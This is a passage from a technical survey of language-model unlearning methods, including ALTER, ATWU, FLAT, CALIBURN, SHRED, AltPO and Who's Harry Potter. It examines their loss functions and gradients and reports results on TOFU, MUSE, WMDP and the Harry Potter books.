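| RMU | 49.4 / 37.0 / 40.1 | 30.2 / 27.3 / 57.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 28.7 / 32.1 / 39.6 | 34.2 / 32.1 / 37.4 |
| LoRA with a shared A and several Bs | 25.7 / 28.8 / 55.3 | 27.1 / 26.3 / 54.1 |
| ALTER | 24.4 / 25.6 / 57.8 | 24.4 / 24.0 / 56.4 |

ALTER lowered both hazardous-knowledge scores to about the level of guessing and lost only two to four points on MMLU. Most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA came from separating the matrices, which raised MMLU by more than 15 points on both models. Sorting tokens by entropy added about two more points. The NPO baseline looks undertrained, because Yang and colleagues reduced NPO's biosecurity accuracy to 26.5% on the same Zephyr model.

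On the Harry Potter books, the improvement from entropy was again small. ALTER's word overlap with the original text was 9.6, against 9.8 for the retrained model and 10.4 for the version without entropy. MMLU was 44.6% with entropy and 43.8% without, down from 46.3% before unlearning. Training took 1.25 times as long.

ETW and ALTER may disagree about what high entropy means because they measure it at different positions. ETW uses the model's uncertainty before a token appears, while ALTER uses the entropy of the model's output at the token's own position, which is normally its prediction for the next token. ALTER's entropy is therefore high at "however", which almost anything can follow, and low at the first half of a technical term, where the rest is nearly certain. The texts also differ, since TOFU has short answers to direct questions and WMDP's forget set consists of specialist papers.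 ETW has better evidence that it finds the right words, because it was checked against human labels, while ALTER's evidence consists of word clouds and benchmark scores.

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) combines entropy with an attribution score, which estimates how relevant each token is to the knowledge in question. It offers both hard selection and soft weights, which can be used with GA, WGA, NPO or RMU, and justifies hard selection as a way to concentrate the update on the most important positions. Yang and colleagues found that soft weights worked better, but they selected tokens by probability alone, so their result may not hold when tokens are selected with a better score.

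### Learning the weights from the retain data

Probability and entropy are both guesses about which tokens matter. *Learning What to Forget* derives an answer from the purpose of unlearning, which is to remove the forget set without harming anything else. For each token i, it defines a retain conflict:

conflict of token i = smallest possible value of (retain loss − its minimum) + (forget loss on token i − its minimum)

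The smallest value is taken over all possible settings of the model's weights. The conflict is low for "Karachi" after a phrase about Hina Ameen's degree, because a model can stop predicting it there and still do well on every other author. But the conflict is high for "of" after "University", because a model can't stop predicting it without getting worse elsewhere.

Computing this directly would require a separate training run for every token. Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), the method built on this idea, instead learns the token weights during unlearning. It multiplies the model's internal activations at each token by a single trained vector and converts the result into a weight between 0 and 1. All token weights start at 0.5. One penalty pushes them toward 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near a chosen fraction ρ. Without the second penalty, training could set every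 token weight to zero and ignore the forget set. Training alternates between updating the token weights and updating the model.

A theorem supports the approach when every structural token has a higher conflict than all the fact-carrying tokens combined. In that case, if ρ is no larger than the true share of fact-carrying tokens, the best solution selects only those tokens. The theorem assumes freely chosen weights and a perfect optimum, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained vector will find the fact-carrying tokens. The developer also has to guess ρ.

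In tests on TOFU and RWKU, ATWU's scores matched the annotated facts much better than SatImp's, which also gave substantial weight to structural words. Adding the learned weights to DPO, NPO, SimNPO and a saturating form of GA improved the balance of forgetting and retention each time. The theorem also requires the saturating form, because the definition of conflict needs a forget loss with a minimum and plain gradient ascent has none.

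## Can an f-divergence balance the loss using forget data alone?

Most of the losses described so far need a retain loss to keep the model usable. Good retain data can be hard to get, because a developer who knows which text to remove may not have a representative sample of everything else. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 6,594 retain examples across four benchmarks, 3,800 of them in TOFU, and argues that collecting such data delays the response to each deletion request. *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that training on retain data may make it harder for the model to separate what to forget from what to keep, since different questions often have similar answers.

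FLAT (forget data only loss adjustment) trains on the forget questions with two answers to each. One is the old answer, which the model should stop giving, and the other is a template answer such as "I don't know". FLAT uses an f-divergence to determine how strongly to train against the old answer and toward the template answer.

### f-divergences and their variational form

An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, write it as

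D_f(P, Q) = sum over x of q(x) × f( p(x)/q(x) )

Here f is a convex function (one that curves upward) with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p log(p/q), and f(u) = (u − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, are also f-divergences.

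Suppose P is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and Q is a fair coin. The KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

This calculation needs the values of p and q, and often only samples are available. The variational form avoids the problem with the conjugate of f, defined as

f*(t) = largest value over u of ( ut − f(u) )

For KL, the expression in brackets is ut − u log u. Its derivative, t − log u − 1, is zero at u = e^(t−1), and substituting that value gives f*(t) = e^(t−1). For any function T,

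D_f(P, Q) ≥ (average of T(x) under P) − (average of f*(T(x)) under Q)

We can estimate both averages from samples. The two sides are equal when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)), which for KL is 1 + log(p(x)/q(x)). With the coins, a crude T that is 1 for heads and 0 for tails gives a bound of 0.22, while the best T, 1.59 for heads and −0.61 for tails, gives the exact divergence, 0.37. The best T depends on the unknown ratio p/q, so Nowozin and colleagues use a neural network as T and train it to raise the bound.

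### How FLAT builds its loss

FLAT begins by pairing each forget question with a template answer. It then computes two averages from the current model:

P_e = average probability of the template answer's tokens

P_f = average probability of the old answer's tokens

These are plain averages of the token probabilities, whereas NPO multiplies the probabilities together and SimNPO takes their geometric mean. Finally, FLAT passes the averages through two fixed functions, g and the conjugate f*:

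FLAT loss = −g(P_e) + f*(g(P_f))

Training lowers this loss by raising P_e and lowering P_f. Wang, Wei and colleagues try four divergences:

| Divergence | g(v) | f*(u) | FLAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ tanh v | u | ½ tanh P_f − ½ tanh P_e |
| Jensen-Shannon | log( 2/(1 + e^(−v)) ) | −log(2 − e^u) | log( (1 + e^(P_f))/2 ) + log( (1 + e^(−P_e))/2 ) |
| Pearson | v | u²/4 + u | P_f + P_f²/4 − P_e |
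| KL | v | e^(u−1) | −P_e + e^(P_f − 1) |

With KL, the loss is 0.94 when a model gives the old answer's tokens an average probability of 0.99 and the template's tokens 0.05. The loss falls to −0.54 when those averages reach 0.10 and 0.95, and it cannot go below −0.63 because both averages lie between 0 and 1. The other three losses have lower limits for the same reason, so FLAT's loss cannot decrease without limit as gradient ascent's does.

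### Does the loss maximise a divergence?

Wang, Wei and colleagues present FLAT as finding the model that maximises the f-divergence between two distributions, one of forget questions with template answers and the other of the same questions with the old answers. But both are collections of text fixed before unlearning starts, so changing the model cannot alter the divergence between them. The divergence is also already at its maximum, because no question-answer pair belongs to both collections. The total variation is therefore 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

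The paper also describes the quantities being compared as a kind of loss between the model's response and each answer. On that reading, the distributions could be those of the model's scores on the two sets of answers, which do change with training. But the divergence would be just as large for a model that scores 0.99 on every old answer and 0.01 on every template as for a model that does the reverse, so maximising it would not determine which answer the model drops.

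The derivation departs from the theory in its choice of g, which sets the direction. The variational form is tight only for the best T, which for KL is 1 + log(p/q). FLAT instead applies g to the language model's average probability, and for KL g(v) = v. Wang, Wei and colleagues list the g functions as optimal variational functions. In *f-GAN*, the same functions for JS, Pearson and KL are output activations, which keep a network's output within the range where f* is defined. Nowozin and colleagues call the choice of activation "somewhat arbitrary".

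The most charitable reading treats the language model as T. The bound then holds, and lowering the FLAT loss raises it, so unlearning trains the model to tell templates from old answers. But T can only take the values that g gives for inputs between 0 and 1, so for KL the bound can never exceed 0.63, while the true divergence is infinite. This reading explains why one term rises and the other falls, but it doesn't show that their balance is the best one, which was the reason for using the divergence.

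Wang, Wei and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. With high probability, an estimate of the divergence from N forget examples differs from the true value by at most a constant times N^(−1/(r+2)), where r is a number between 0 and 2 that reflects how complex the allowed functions T are. With r = 1, ten times as many examples would roughly halve the error. The theorem tells us little about FLAT, for three reasons:

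- The estimate in the proof uses the best T in the allowed class, and FLAT never searches for it.
- The proof assumes that the ratio of the two densities stays between two positive constants. Both distributions must then cover the same pairs, and templates and old answers do not.
- The proof also requires f to be smooth and strongly convex, which rules out total variation.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem bounds only the error in measuring a divergence, not how much the model forgets or how much other knowledge it keeps.

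### The forgetting weights

FLAT's behaviour is easier to see in its gradient. For an old answer of n tokens, P_f is the sum of the token probabilities divided by n. The gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p, so the forget term contributes, for each token,

s_f × (1/n) × p × (gradient of log p)

where s_f is the slope of f*(g(v)) at v = P_f. Apart from s_f and 1/n, which are the same for every token in the answer, this is the weight that WGA uses with α = 1. Averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms is enough to produce it, and the divergence only supplies s_f.

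The template term has the same form with the opposite sign and its own slope, s_e. Here the factor p is a drawback because it makes FLAT very slow to teach an unlikely first word of a refusal. When a template token has probability 0.001, ordinary training pushes its logit with a strength of 0.999, while FLAT pushes it with a strength of about 0.001, ignoring the slope and the length.

The slopes change as follows over the course of unlearning:

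| Divergence | s_f as P_f falls from 1 to 0 | s_e as P_e rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.21 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.21 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.73 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.27 |
| Pearson | 1.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 throughout |
| KL | 1.00 to 0.37 | 1.00 throughout |

None of the slopes changes by more than a factor of 2.7, so all four losses are gently curved. Most of the fading comes from p, which is present under every divergence. Since the overall scale of the loss matters little under AdamW, the main difference between the four is the ratio of s_f to s_e, which starts at about 0.4 for total variation, 1.0 for KL, and 1.5 for JS and Pearson. These modest differences may explain why the four variants score so similarly on TOFU. The simplest test would be to train on P_f − P_e with no divergence, but the paper's ablations do not include it.

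### Results on Harry Potter and TOFU

For the Harry Potter test, Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the books and used the original versions as the retrained models. They unlearned 400 passages, then gave each model 200-token openings and measured how closely its continuation matched the book, using ROUGE and BLEU, another score for overlapping text. On Llama-2-7B, BLEU was 4.05 before unlearning and 0.49 for the retrained model. After unlearning, it was 0.68 for FLAT with total variation, 0.77 for DPO and 0.98 for NPO. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks fell slightly, from 56.2% to 55.9%.

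FLAT did less well on OPT-2.7B, a smaller model. BLEU was 4.12 before unlearning and 2.61 for the retrained model, but between 1.19 and 1.27 after FLAT. The model had forgotten too much, and its score was nearly as far below the retrained model's as the original score had been above it. FLAT ran at a learning rate of 0.0000002 in these tests, while the baselines used the rates from their own papers, so smaller steps may account for some of FLAT's advantage in preserving utility.

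TOFU shows most clearly what happens without retain data. Each cell gives FQ and MU for Llama-2-7B after the final epoch:

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | below 0.001 / 0.63 | below 0.001 / 0.63 | below 0.001 / 0.63 |
| GA | 0.014 / 0.63 | 0.004 / 0.35 | below 0.001 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.007 / 0.63 | below 0.001 / 0.46 | 0.002 / 0.31 |
| DPO with templates | 0.054 / 0.64 | below 0.001 / 0.00 | 0.006 / 0.00 |
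| SimPO with templates | 0.054 / 0.63 | below 0.001 / 0.00 | 0.001 / 0.00 |
| FLAT, total variation | 0.054 / 0.64 | 0.022 / 0.02 | 0.001 / 0.16 |
| FLAT, total variation, with a retain loss | not reported | 0.145 / 0.49 | 0.077 / 0.52 |

With forget data alone, FLAT kept all of the model's utility on the 1% split but lost nearly all of it at 5%, where even GA did better, and three quarters of it at 10%. With a retain loss, FLAT reached the best FQ on both larger splits and recovered most of the utility. Wang, Wei and colleagues say that retain data helps here because TOFU's invented authors are easy to tell apart, and that their main concern is cases where only the forget data is known.

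They count an FQ above 0.01 as success, but the usual threshold is 0.05. On the 1% split with Llama-2-7B, KL scored 0.029 and the other three variants each scored 0.054, so KL fails by the usual threshold and the others barely pass. On Phi-1.5, all four fail, with scores between 0.007 and 0.014.

These differences are also smaller than they look. The test compares 40 values with 40 others, so only certain FQ scores are possible, and 0.054, 0.029 and 0.014 are consecutive ones. Each step down means the largest gap between the two distributions has grown by one fortieth. Different methods therefore often get identical scores, which are only weak evidence that the models are alike.

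The probabilities suggest that FLAT forgot less than its FQ implies. On the 1% split, the original model assigned the old answers an average length-adjusted probability of 0.99, and the retrained model assigned them 0.18. After FLAT, it was between 0.51 and 0.53 for three of the divergences and 0.76 for KL.

### MUSE news separates the four divergences

On the MUSE news articles, the four variants gave very different results:

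| Model | VerbMem, forget set | KnowMem, forget set | KnowMem, retain set | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAT, total variation | 1.7 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 45.4 |
| FLAT, Jensen-Shannon | 1.9 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 47.1 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| FLAT, Pearson | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 26.8 |

The model kept more than half of the knowledge it was meant to retain with total variation and JS, and essentially none with KL and Pearson. The paper counts any score above zero on the retain set as a pass, so Pearson passes with 0.2. Wang, Wei and colleagues also describe KL as the most consistent of the four, but that judgement comes from an ablation on TOFU.

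In the two variants that collapsed, s_e stays at 1 however well the model has learned the template. In the two that did not collapse, s_e falls by about half. This pattern fits the idea that endless training on refusals caused the collapse, but with only four results it could easily be a coincidence.

All four variants also forgot too much by the PrivLeak measure. Wang, Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation but also question the measure. The forget set and the comparison articles come from different dates, and the attack used in the measure may be picking up that difference.

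### What the ablations isolate

To show that the divergence helps, Wang, Wei and colleagues compared FLAT with DPO and SimPO, using the same questions and templates. They say that only the weighting differs, but they note elsewhere that FLAT, unlike DPO, also averages over tokens and drops the logarithm. On TOFU's 1% split, the three methods scored almost the same. On the larger splits, DPO and SimPO lost all their utility while FLAT kept a little. On the Harry Potter books with Llama-2-7B, FLAT with KL was somewhat closer to the retrained model, with a combined BLEU and ROUGE gap of 0.21 against 0.27 for SimPO. FLAT's formula as a whole therefore seems slightly better than the alternatives, but because it differs in several ways, these tests can't show that the divergence is the reason.

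The choice of template mattered more. On the 1% split with KL, the results were:

| Template answer | FQ | MU | ROUGE, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.029 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| A random ordinary answer | 0.007 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| An answer written by GPT-4o to avoid the facts | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The model trained with GPT-4o's answers still reproduced nearly all of the old text. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to repeat words from the question, which makes its answers resemble the true ones. The gradient supports this explanation, because when a token appears in the same place in both answers, the loss pushes its probability both up and down, and the two effects largely cancel. An alternate answer that follows the old one's wording could have the same problem. On the Harry Potter books, the refusals and the ordinary answers worked about equally well.

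### Tests by other groups

FLAT's results have not replicated closely elsewhere. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng et al., 2025), which shares an author with the FLAT paper, reran the Pearson variant on TOFU's 1% split. It measured an FQ of 0.003 on Llama-2-7B, where the FLAT paper reports 0.054, and 0.054 on Phi-1.5, where the FLAT paper reports 0.014. Each difference is a few steps on the 40-question scale, so the ranking of methods on this split is probably unreliable.

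Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tested FLAT on CodeLlama-7B, a model for writing programs. The tasks were to forget copyrighted files, insecure code and outdated library functions. Jiang and colleagues measured utility by whether the model could still solve programming problems, and compared methods by the share of competing results that each one beat on forgetting or utility without being worse on the other:

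| Task | GA | DPO | NPO | FLAT (KL) | PROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted code | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.418 |
| Insecure code | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.245 | 0.061 | 0.704 |
| Outdated functions | 0.315 | 0.206 | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.580 |

PROD, their own method, trains the model toward an edited version of its original predictions. FLAT did worse than GA on all three tasks. On the copyrighted files, the older methods reached about 90% forgetting, but the models lost more than 60% of their utility and some refused to write code at all. Three programmers who compared outputs without knowing their source preferred PROD to FLAT 87% of the time.

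Two choices by Jiang and colleagues may have put FLAT at a disadvantage. They picked each method's learning rate by forgetting score alone, which favours settings that forget too much. They also used FLAT's KL variant, citing its strong results in the original paper, although it was one of the variants that collapsed on MUSE news.

*CALIBURN* includes a test on WMDP with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. It reports FLAT at more than one setting, which shows how abruptly the method fails. Cells give accuracy on the hazardous questions, then on MMLU:

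| Method | Biosecurity / MMLU | Cybersecurity / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% / 58.1% | 44.0% / 58.1% |
| FLAT, one epoch | 63.6% / 58.1% | 42.6% / 58.5% |
| FLAT, two epochs | 25.6% / 27.2% | 24.5% / 23.2% |
| SimNPO | 27.1% / 47.4% | 34.2% / 54.3% |
| CALIBURN | 28.4% / 51.4% | 28.7% / 53.0% |
| RMU, with retain data | 31.9% / 57.2% | 26.9% / 57.8% |

FLAT changed almost nothing after one epoch, but after two, MMLU accuracy had fallen to about chance, even though the cybersecurity run used a lower learning rate for its second setting. An intermediate setting may work better, but a developer without retain data would have trouble finding it.

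FLAT did better at removing Harry Potter knowledge from Mistral-NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, when training changed only a small LoRA correction. The model could no longer answer any of the questions about the books, and its MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.4% to 67.0%. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell more, from 66.5% to 56.2%.

### CALIBURN's self-calibrated weight

CALIBURN also aims to work with the forget set alone, but it needs no template answers. It starts from token-wise NPO and replaces the original model's probability with 1 − p, where p is the current probability of the token:

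CALIBURN loss for one token = log( 1 + (p/(1 − p))^β )

The 1 − p in the denominator stays fixed while the gradient is computed. By the same steps as for NPO, the forgetting weight is

w = β p^β / ( p^β + (1 − p)^β )

averaged over the tokens of the answer. With β = 4, and leaving out the constant factor β, the weight is almost 1 at a probability of 0.9, 0.97 at 0.7, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.3. CALIBURN therefore acts as gradient ascent on tokens the model still favours and almost stops once a token's probability drops below about 0.3, so it shares WGA's weakness with sampled answers.

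The paper motivates the formula by treating 1 − p as a second model to compare against, although the values of 1 − p for all the tokens in a vocabulary add up to far more than 1 and so aren't a probability distribution. The formula still works as a weighting curve, and it needs no frozen copy of the original model, which cut peak memory use by 12% compared with NPO.

In an ablation on 132 short question-answer pairs about Harry Potter, the full method lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on questions about the books from 40.0 to 0.7. The score fell only to 21.2 with the original model's probability in place of 1 − p, and only to 35.0 with one weight per answer. MMLU fell from 60.5% to between 59.1% and 60.3% in all three cases. Weighting each token separately mattered most, which agrees with the earlier comparisons of token-wise and answer-wise losses.

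### Can retain data be dropped?

CALIBURN has the best WMDP result in that table among the methods without retain data, but its MMLU score still fell by five to seven points, while RMU with retain data lost one point or less. Retain data helped in the same way when CALIBURN unlearned the full text of the Harry Potter books. MMLU fell from 60.5% to 52.2% without a retain loss and to 59.5% with one, and forgetting was also slightly better with the retain loss.

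On TOFU, every method in the CALIBURN comparison, including CALIBURN itself, used a retain loss, because none kept a meaningful MU without one. Even with the retain loss, CALIBURN passed the FQ threshold only on the 1% split with Phi-1.5. Its MU on the 5% split was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for both WGA and the original model.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for dropping retain data in *SHRED*. Their method trains the model to match its own original predictions on the forget set, except at the least likely tokens in each text, where it removes the memorised token from the target. The remaining tokens stand in for a retain set. When they varied the share of tokens to forget, 50% to 75% gave the best balance. Forgetting all of them, which leaves no tokens to preserve the model's original predictions, gave a worse one.

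On the MUSE news articles, SHRED matched the retrained model's forgetting much more closely than FLAT did. Its VerbMem was 20.2, compared with 20.8 for the retrained model and below 2 for FLAT's variants. But its KnowMem on the retain set was 38.9, about the same as FLAT with JS and close to a third below the retrained model's 55.0.

On TOFU's 10% split, SHRED reached an MU of 0.66 without any retain data, higher than the retrained model's 0.61. But the model's average probability of correct answers about the authors it was supposed to keep fell from 0.99 to 0.74, while a baseline that used retain data stayed at 0.99. MU still rose because the model got better at questions about real authors and world facts. Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning on the invented authors had crowded out this knowledge, and that unlearning some of them restored it.

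Without retain data, unlearning therefore harms performance most on the data closest to the forget set, and a broad measure of utility can miss this harm. A company that deletes one customer's record this way would need to check the model's answers about other customers, since the model's exam scores might not change at all.

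## What should the model learn to say in place of the forgotten answer?

After a company makes its model forget a customer's record, the model still has to reply when a user asks about that customer. NPO doesn't specify what the reply should be, so the model may produce a plausible guess or a string of fragments.

Experiments using NPO with a retain loss on TOFU have had different results. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the model gave believable wrong answers, such as the blacksmith and the midwife. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024), when asked what the father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa did for a living, the model replied with fragments beginning "bHs she San's his el friend". Other replies were fluent but contradicted the question, sometimes by changing the author's name.

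Mekala and colleagues object to gibberish replies for two reasons. A retrained model would make a sensible guess about an author it had never read about, so a model that can't has lost an ability. Gibberish may also reveal what the developer removed, because a model that breaks down on only one name draws attention to that name.

TOFU's usual scores, forget quality (FQ) and model utility (MU), don't detect either problem. Mekala and colleagues used these two scores to choose each method's settings, and they tried learning rates up to five times the 0.00001 that Zhang and colleagues used. Their search may therefore have picked an NPO model that forgot well but wrote badly.

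Retain data can prevent some of the damage. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RWKU to measure how readable a model's replies about the forgotten people were. NPO without retain data lowered the score from 94.0 to 39.9, and adding an ordinary retain loss brought it back to 89.7. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports evidence that NPO steers the model toward a stable target, even though its loss specifies no preferred answer. How much harm this omission does depends on the training setup.

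### Restoring the preferred answer

Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO), Mekala and colleagues' method, puts back the half of DPO that NPO deletes. It starts by having the original model rewrite each forget answer. The prompt contains the question and the true answer, and asks for another version with different plausible facts. Mekala and colleagues sample five alternate answers per question. For a question about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, they got these:

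| Answer | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Civil engineer | Unemployed |
| Alternate 1 | Florist | Renowned chef |
| Alternates 2 and 3 | Renowned chef | Leading scientist |
| Alternate 4 | Dentist | Financial advisor |
| Alternate 5 | Audiologist | Veterinarian |

Each alternate answer y_a then becomes the preferred answer in a DPO loss, and the old answer y_f becomes the dispreferred one:

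AltPO loss = average over alternates of −(2/β) log σ( β log(p(y_a)/p_ref(y_a)) − β log(p(y_f)/p_ref(y_f)) ) + w_r × retain loss

The retain loss is the ordinary training loss, and w_r is its weight. Write r_a and r_f for the two probability ratios. By the same steps as for NPO, the gradient for one pair is

( 2r_f^β / (r_f^β + r_a^β) ) × ( gradient of log p(y_f) − gradient of log p(y_a) )

The fraction is NPO's forgetting weight with r_a^β in place of 1. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the old answer becomes less likely, but unlike NPO's weight, it also shrinks as the alternate becomes more likely. With β = 0.1, if the old answer is now a million times less likely than at the start and the florist answer is a million times more likely, the weight is 0.12, compared with 0.40 under NPO. AltPO therefore suppresses the old answer less strongly once the model has learned the alternate.

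As with FLAT, the two pushes cancel on words that both answers share. The original answer and the florist answer both begin "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are", so the loss acts only from where they diverge. This leaves some ordinary words alone without explicit importance weights. AltPO prompts for different facts, so the words that carry the facts should still differ.

AltPO also teaches unlikely words such as "florist" faster than FLAT, because it trains on log-probabilities and avoids the factor p that slows FLAT down.

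### Two scores for the replies

Mekala and colleagues add two metrics for the model's replies about the forgotten authors. One, forget utility (FU), is the share of replies that a judge, GPT-4o mini, accepts as coherent and consistent with the question. The judge rejects replies that change a name but accepts clear refusals. FU doesn't measure whether the replies are true or whether the model has forgotten anything, so the original model scores 1.0.

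Like FQ, cleanness indistinguishability (CI) is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, with the same 0.05 threshold. A small classifier estimates the probability that each reply is not gibberish, and the test compares these probabilities for the unlearned and retrained models. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) similarly scores the plausibility of TOFU replies as well as leakage.

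The results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% split, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | FQ | CI | MU | FU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2 × 10^−20 | 0.00017 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO and NPO are about equally good at forgetting, as measured by FQ, and both keep the original model's utility, but AltPO's replies are much better. The same pattern held on the 5% split, where AltPO scored 0.26 on FQ and 0.83 on FU, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 for NPO. AltPO's remaining failures were mostly small changes to names.

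Gibberish doesn't explain all of NPO's low FU. The classifier gave NPO's replies an average probability of 0.72 of being clean, so many of the replies that the judge rejected probably read well but did not fit the question. Mekala and colleagues' ablation table also lists NPO's FU on this split as 0.52, not 0.20, without explaining the difference. AltPO's FU is higher than either figure, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

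CI is so sensitive that the original model, which writes fluently, fails it on the 10% split, so a low CI can reflect small differences in style. AltPO also failed it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, with a CI of 0.00003, although its FQ was 0.51 and its FU 0.86. For most purposes, FU gives a clearer idea of what users would see.

### Which parts of AltPO do the work

To separate the effects of the positive and negative halves, Mekala and colleagues trained versions of AltPO that lacked one part. They also replaced the DPO form with a plain difference of log-likelihoods, which works like gradient ascent on the old answer. All of these results are for the 10% split:

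| Training on the forget questions | FQ | MU | FU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer only (NPO) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Alternates only, DPO form | 2.5 × 10^−12 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Alternates only, ordinary training loss | 2.2 × 10^−15 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Both, plain log-likelihoods | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Both, DPO form (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Both, alternates from a model that never saw TOFU | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

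The model can learn a new answer without losing the old one. Training on alternate answers alone gave fluent replies but left FQ close to zero, probably because the true answer was still far more likely than the false ones in the Truth Ratio. The negative term in the loss makes the model forget, and the positive term keeps its replies sensible. The DPO form of the loss also matters, because the version without it has no fading weight and lost much of its FU.

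The number of alternates, M, affects how sure the model is of its new answers. Mekala and colleagues worry that a single alternate would teach the model to repeat one false fact with confidence. They measured self-confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own replies on forget questions:

| Model | FQ | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AltPO, M = 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| AltPO, M = 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
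| AltPO, M = 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AltPO, M = 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Confidence falls steadily as M grows, and MU hardly changes. The FQ figures are noisier, and the case for choosing five over ten is weak because both pass the 0.05 threshold. The last row also shows that lowering confidence makes a model safer to use but less like the retrained model, which is confident about its invented answers.

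AltPO did much worse in a later comparison by Dorna and colleagues, whose team included AltPO's two lead authors. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and combined scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. AltPO and NPO tied at 0.15 overall, far behind SimNPO at 0.53. AltPO and NPO also both scored 0.06 on privacy, which the team measured with four attacks that try to detect training data. AltPO's forgetting score was 0.63, about twice the retrained model's 0.31, so it had made the old answers too unlikely.

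An attacker who can read probabilities may therefore still spot an AltPO model, even if its replies are sensible. Because the tuning did not use the privacy scores, it favoured settings that forget too much. Dorna and colleagues also found that a different ranking procedure gave a very different order. Even so, fluent replies solve only part of the privacy problem that motivated AltPO.

### Replacing single words

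Earlier work replaced the distinctive words in a text instead of rewriting whole answers. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. For each position in the text, they estimated which word a model that had never read the books would predict:

1. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, which the paper calls anchor terms, and a generic substitute for each. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Harry became "Jon".
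2. The original model read the text with the substitutes in place and predicted each next token.
3. A copy of the model that had trained further on the books read the original text. Eldan and Russinovich lowered the logit of every token that this copy favoured more strongly.

If z is a token's logit in step 2 and z_copy its logit in step 3, the final logit is z − α × max(0, z_copy − z), with α = 5. The token with the highest final logit became the training label at that position, while the input remained the original text. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next token fell from 0.22 to zero within 120 training steps, and the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

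Word-by-word substitution creates contradictions. If Harry introduces himself by name, the substituted labels teach the model that a character called Harry says his name is Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that this made the model's writing inconsistent, so they dropped repeated anchor terms from the loss and lowered the logits of substitutes that had already appeared. AltPO mostly avoids this problem within an answer because the model writes each alternate answer as a whole.

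A score for familiarity with the books, based on GPT-4's grading of 300 completions, fell from 0.29 to 0.007. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%. Using the anchor terms without the further-trained copy could match the familiarity score, but HellaSwag accuracy fell to 54%. The unlearned model kept some knowledge of the books. It still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it could supply the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that questions in Russian easily drew out facts about Harry Potter after unlearning.

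Eldan and Russinovich expect the method to work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more general ideas. Their use of GPT-4 to find the distinctive terms is also a practical difficulty because GPT-4 already knew the books, but they report preliminary signs that a model without that knowledge can still find them.

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) requires no list of substitutes. The method subtracts a constant from the logit of each memorised token in the original model's predictions, then trains the model to match the adjusted probabilities. The token that was second most likely usually becomes the most likely. A variant adjusts only nouns and named entities, which a grammar parser identifies.

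### What happens to other knowledge

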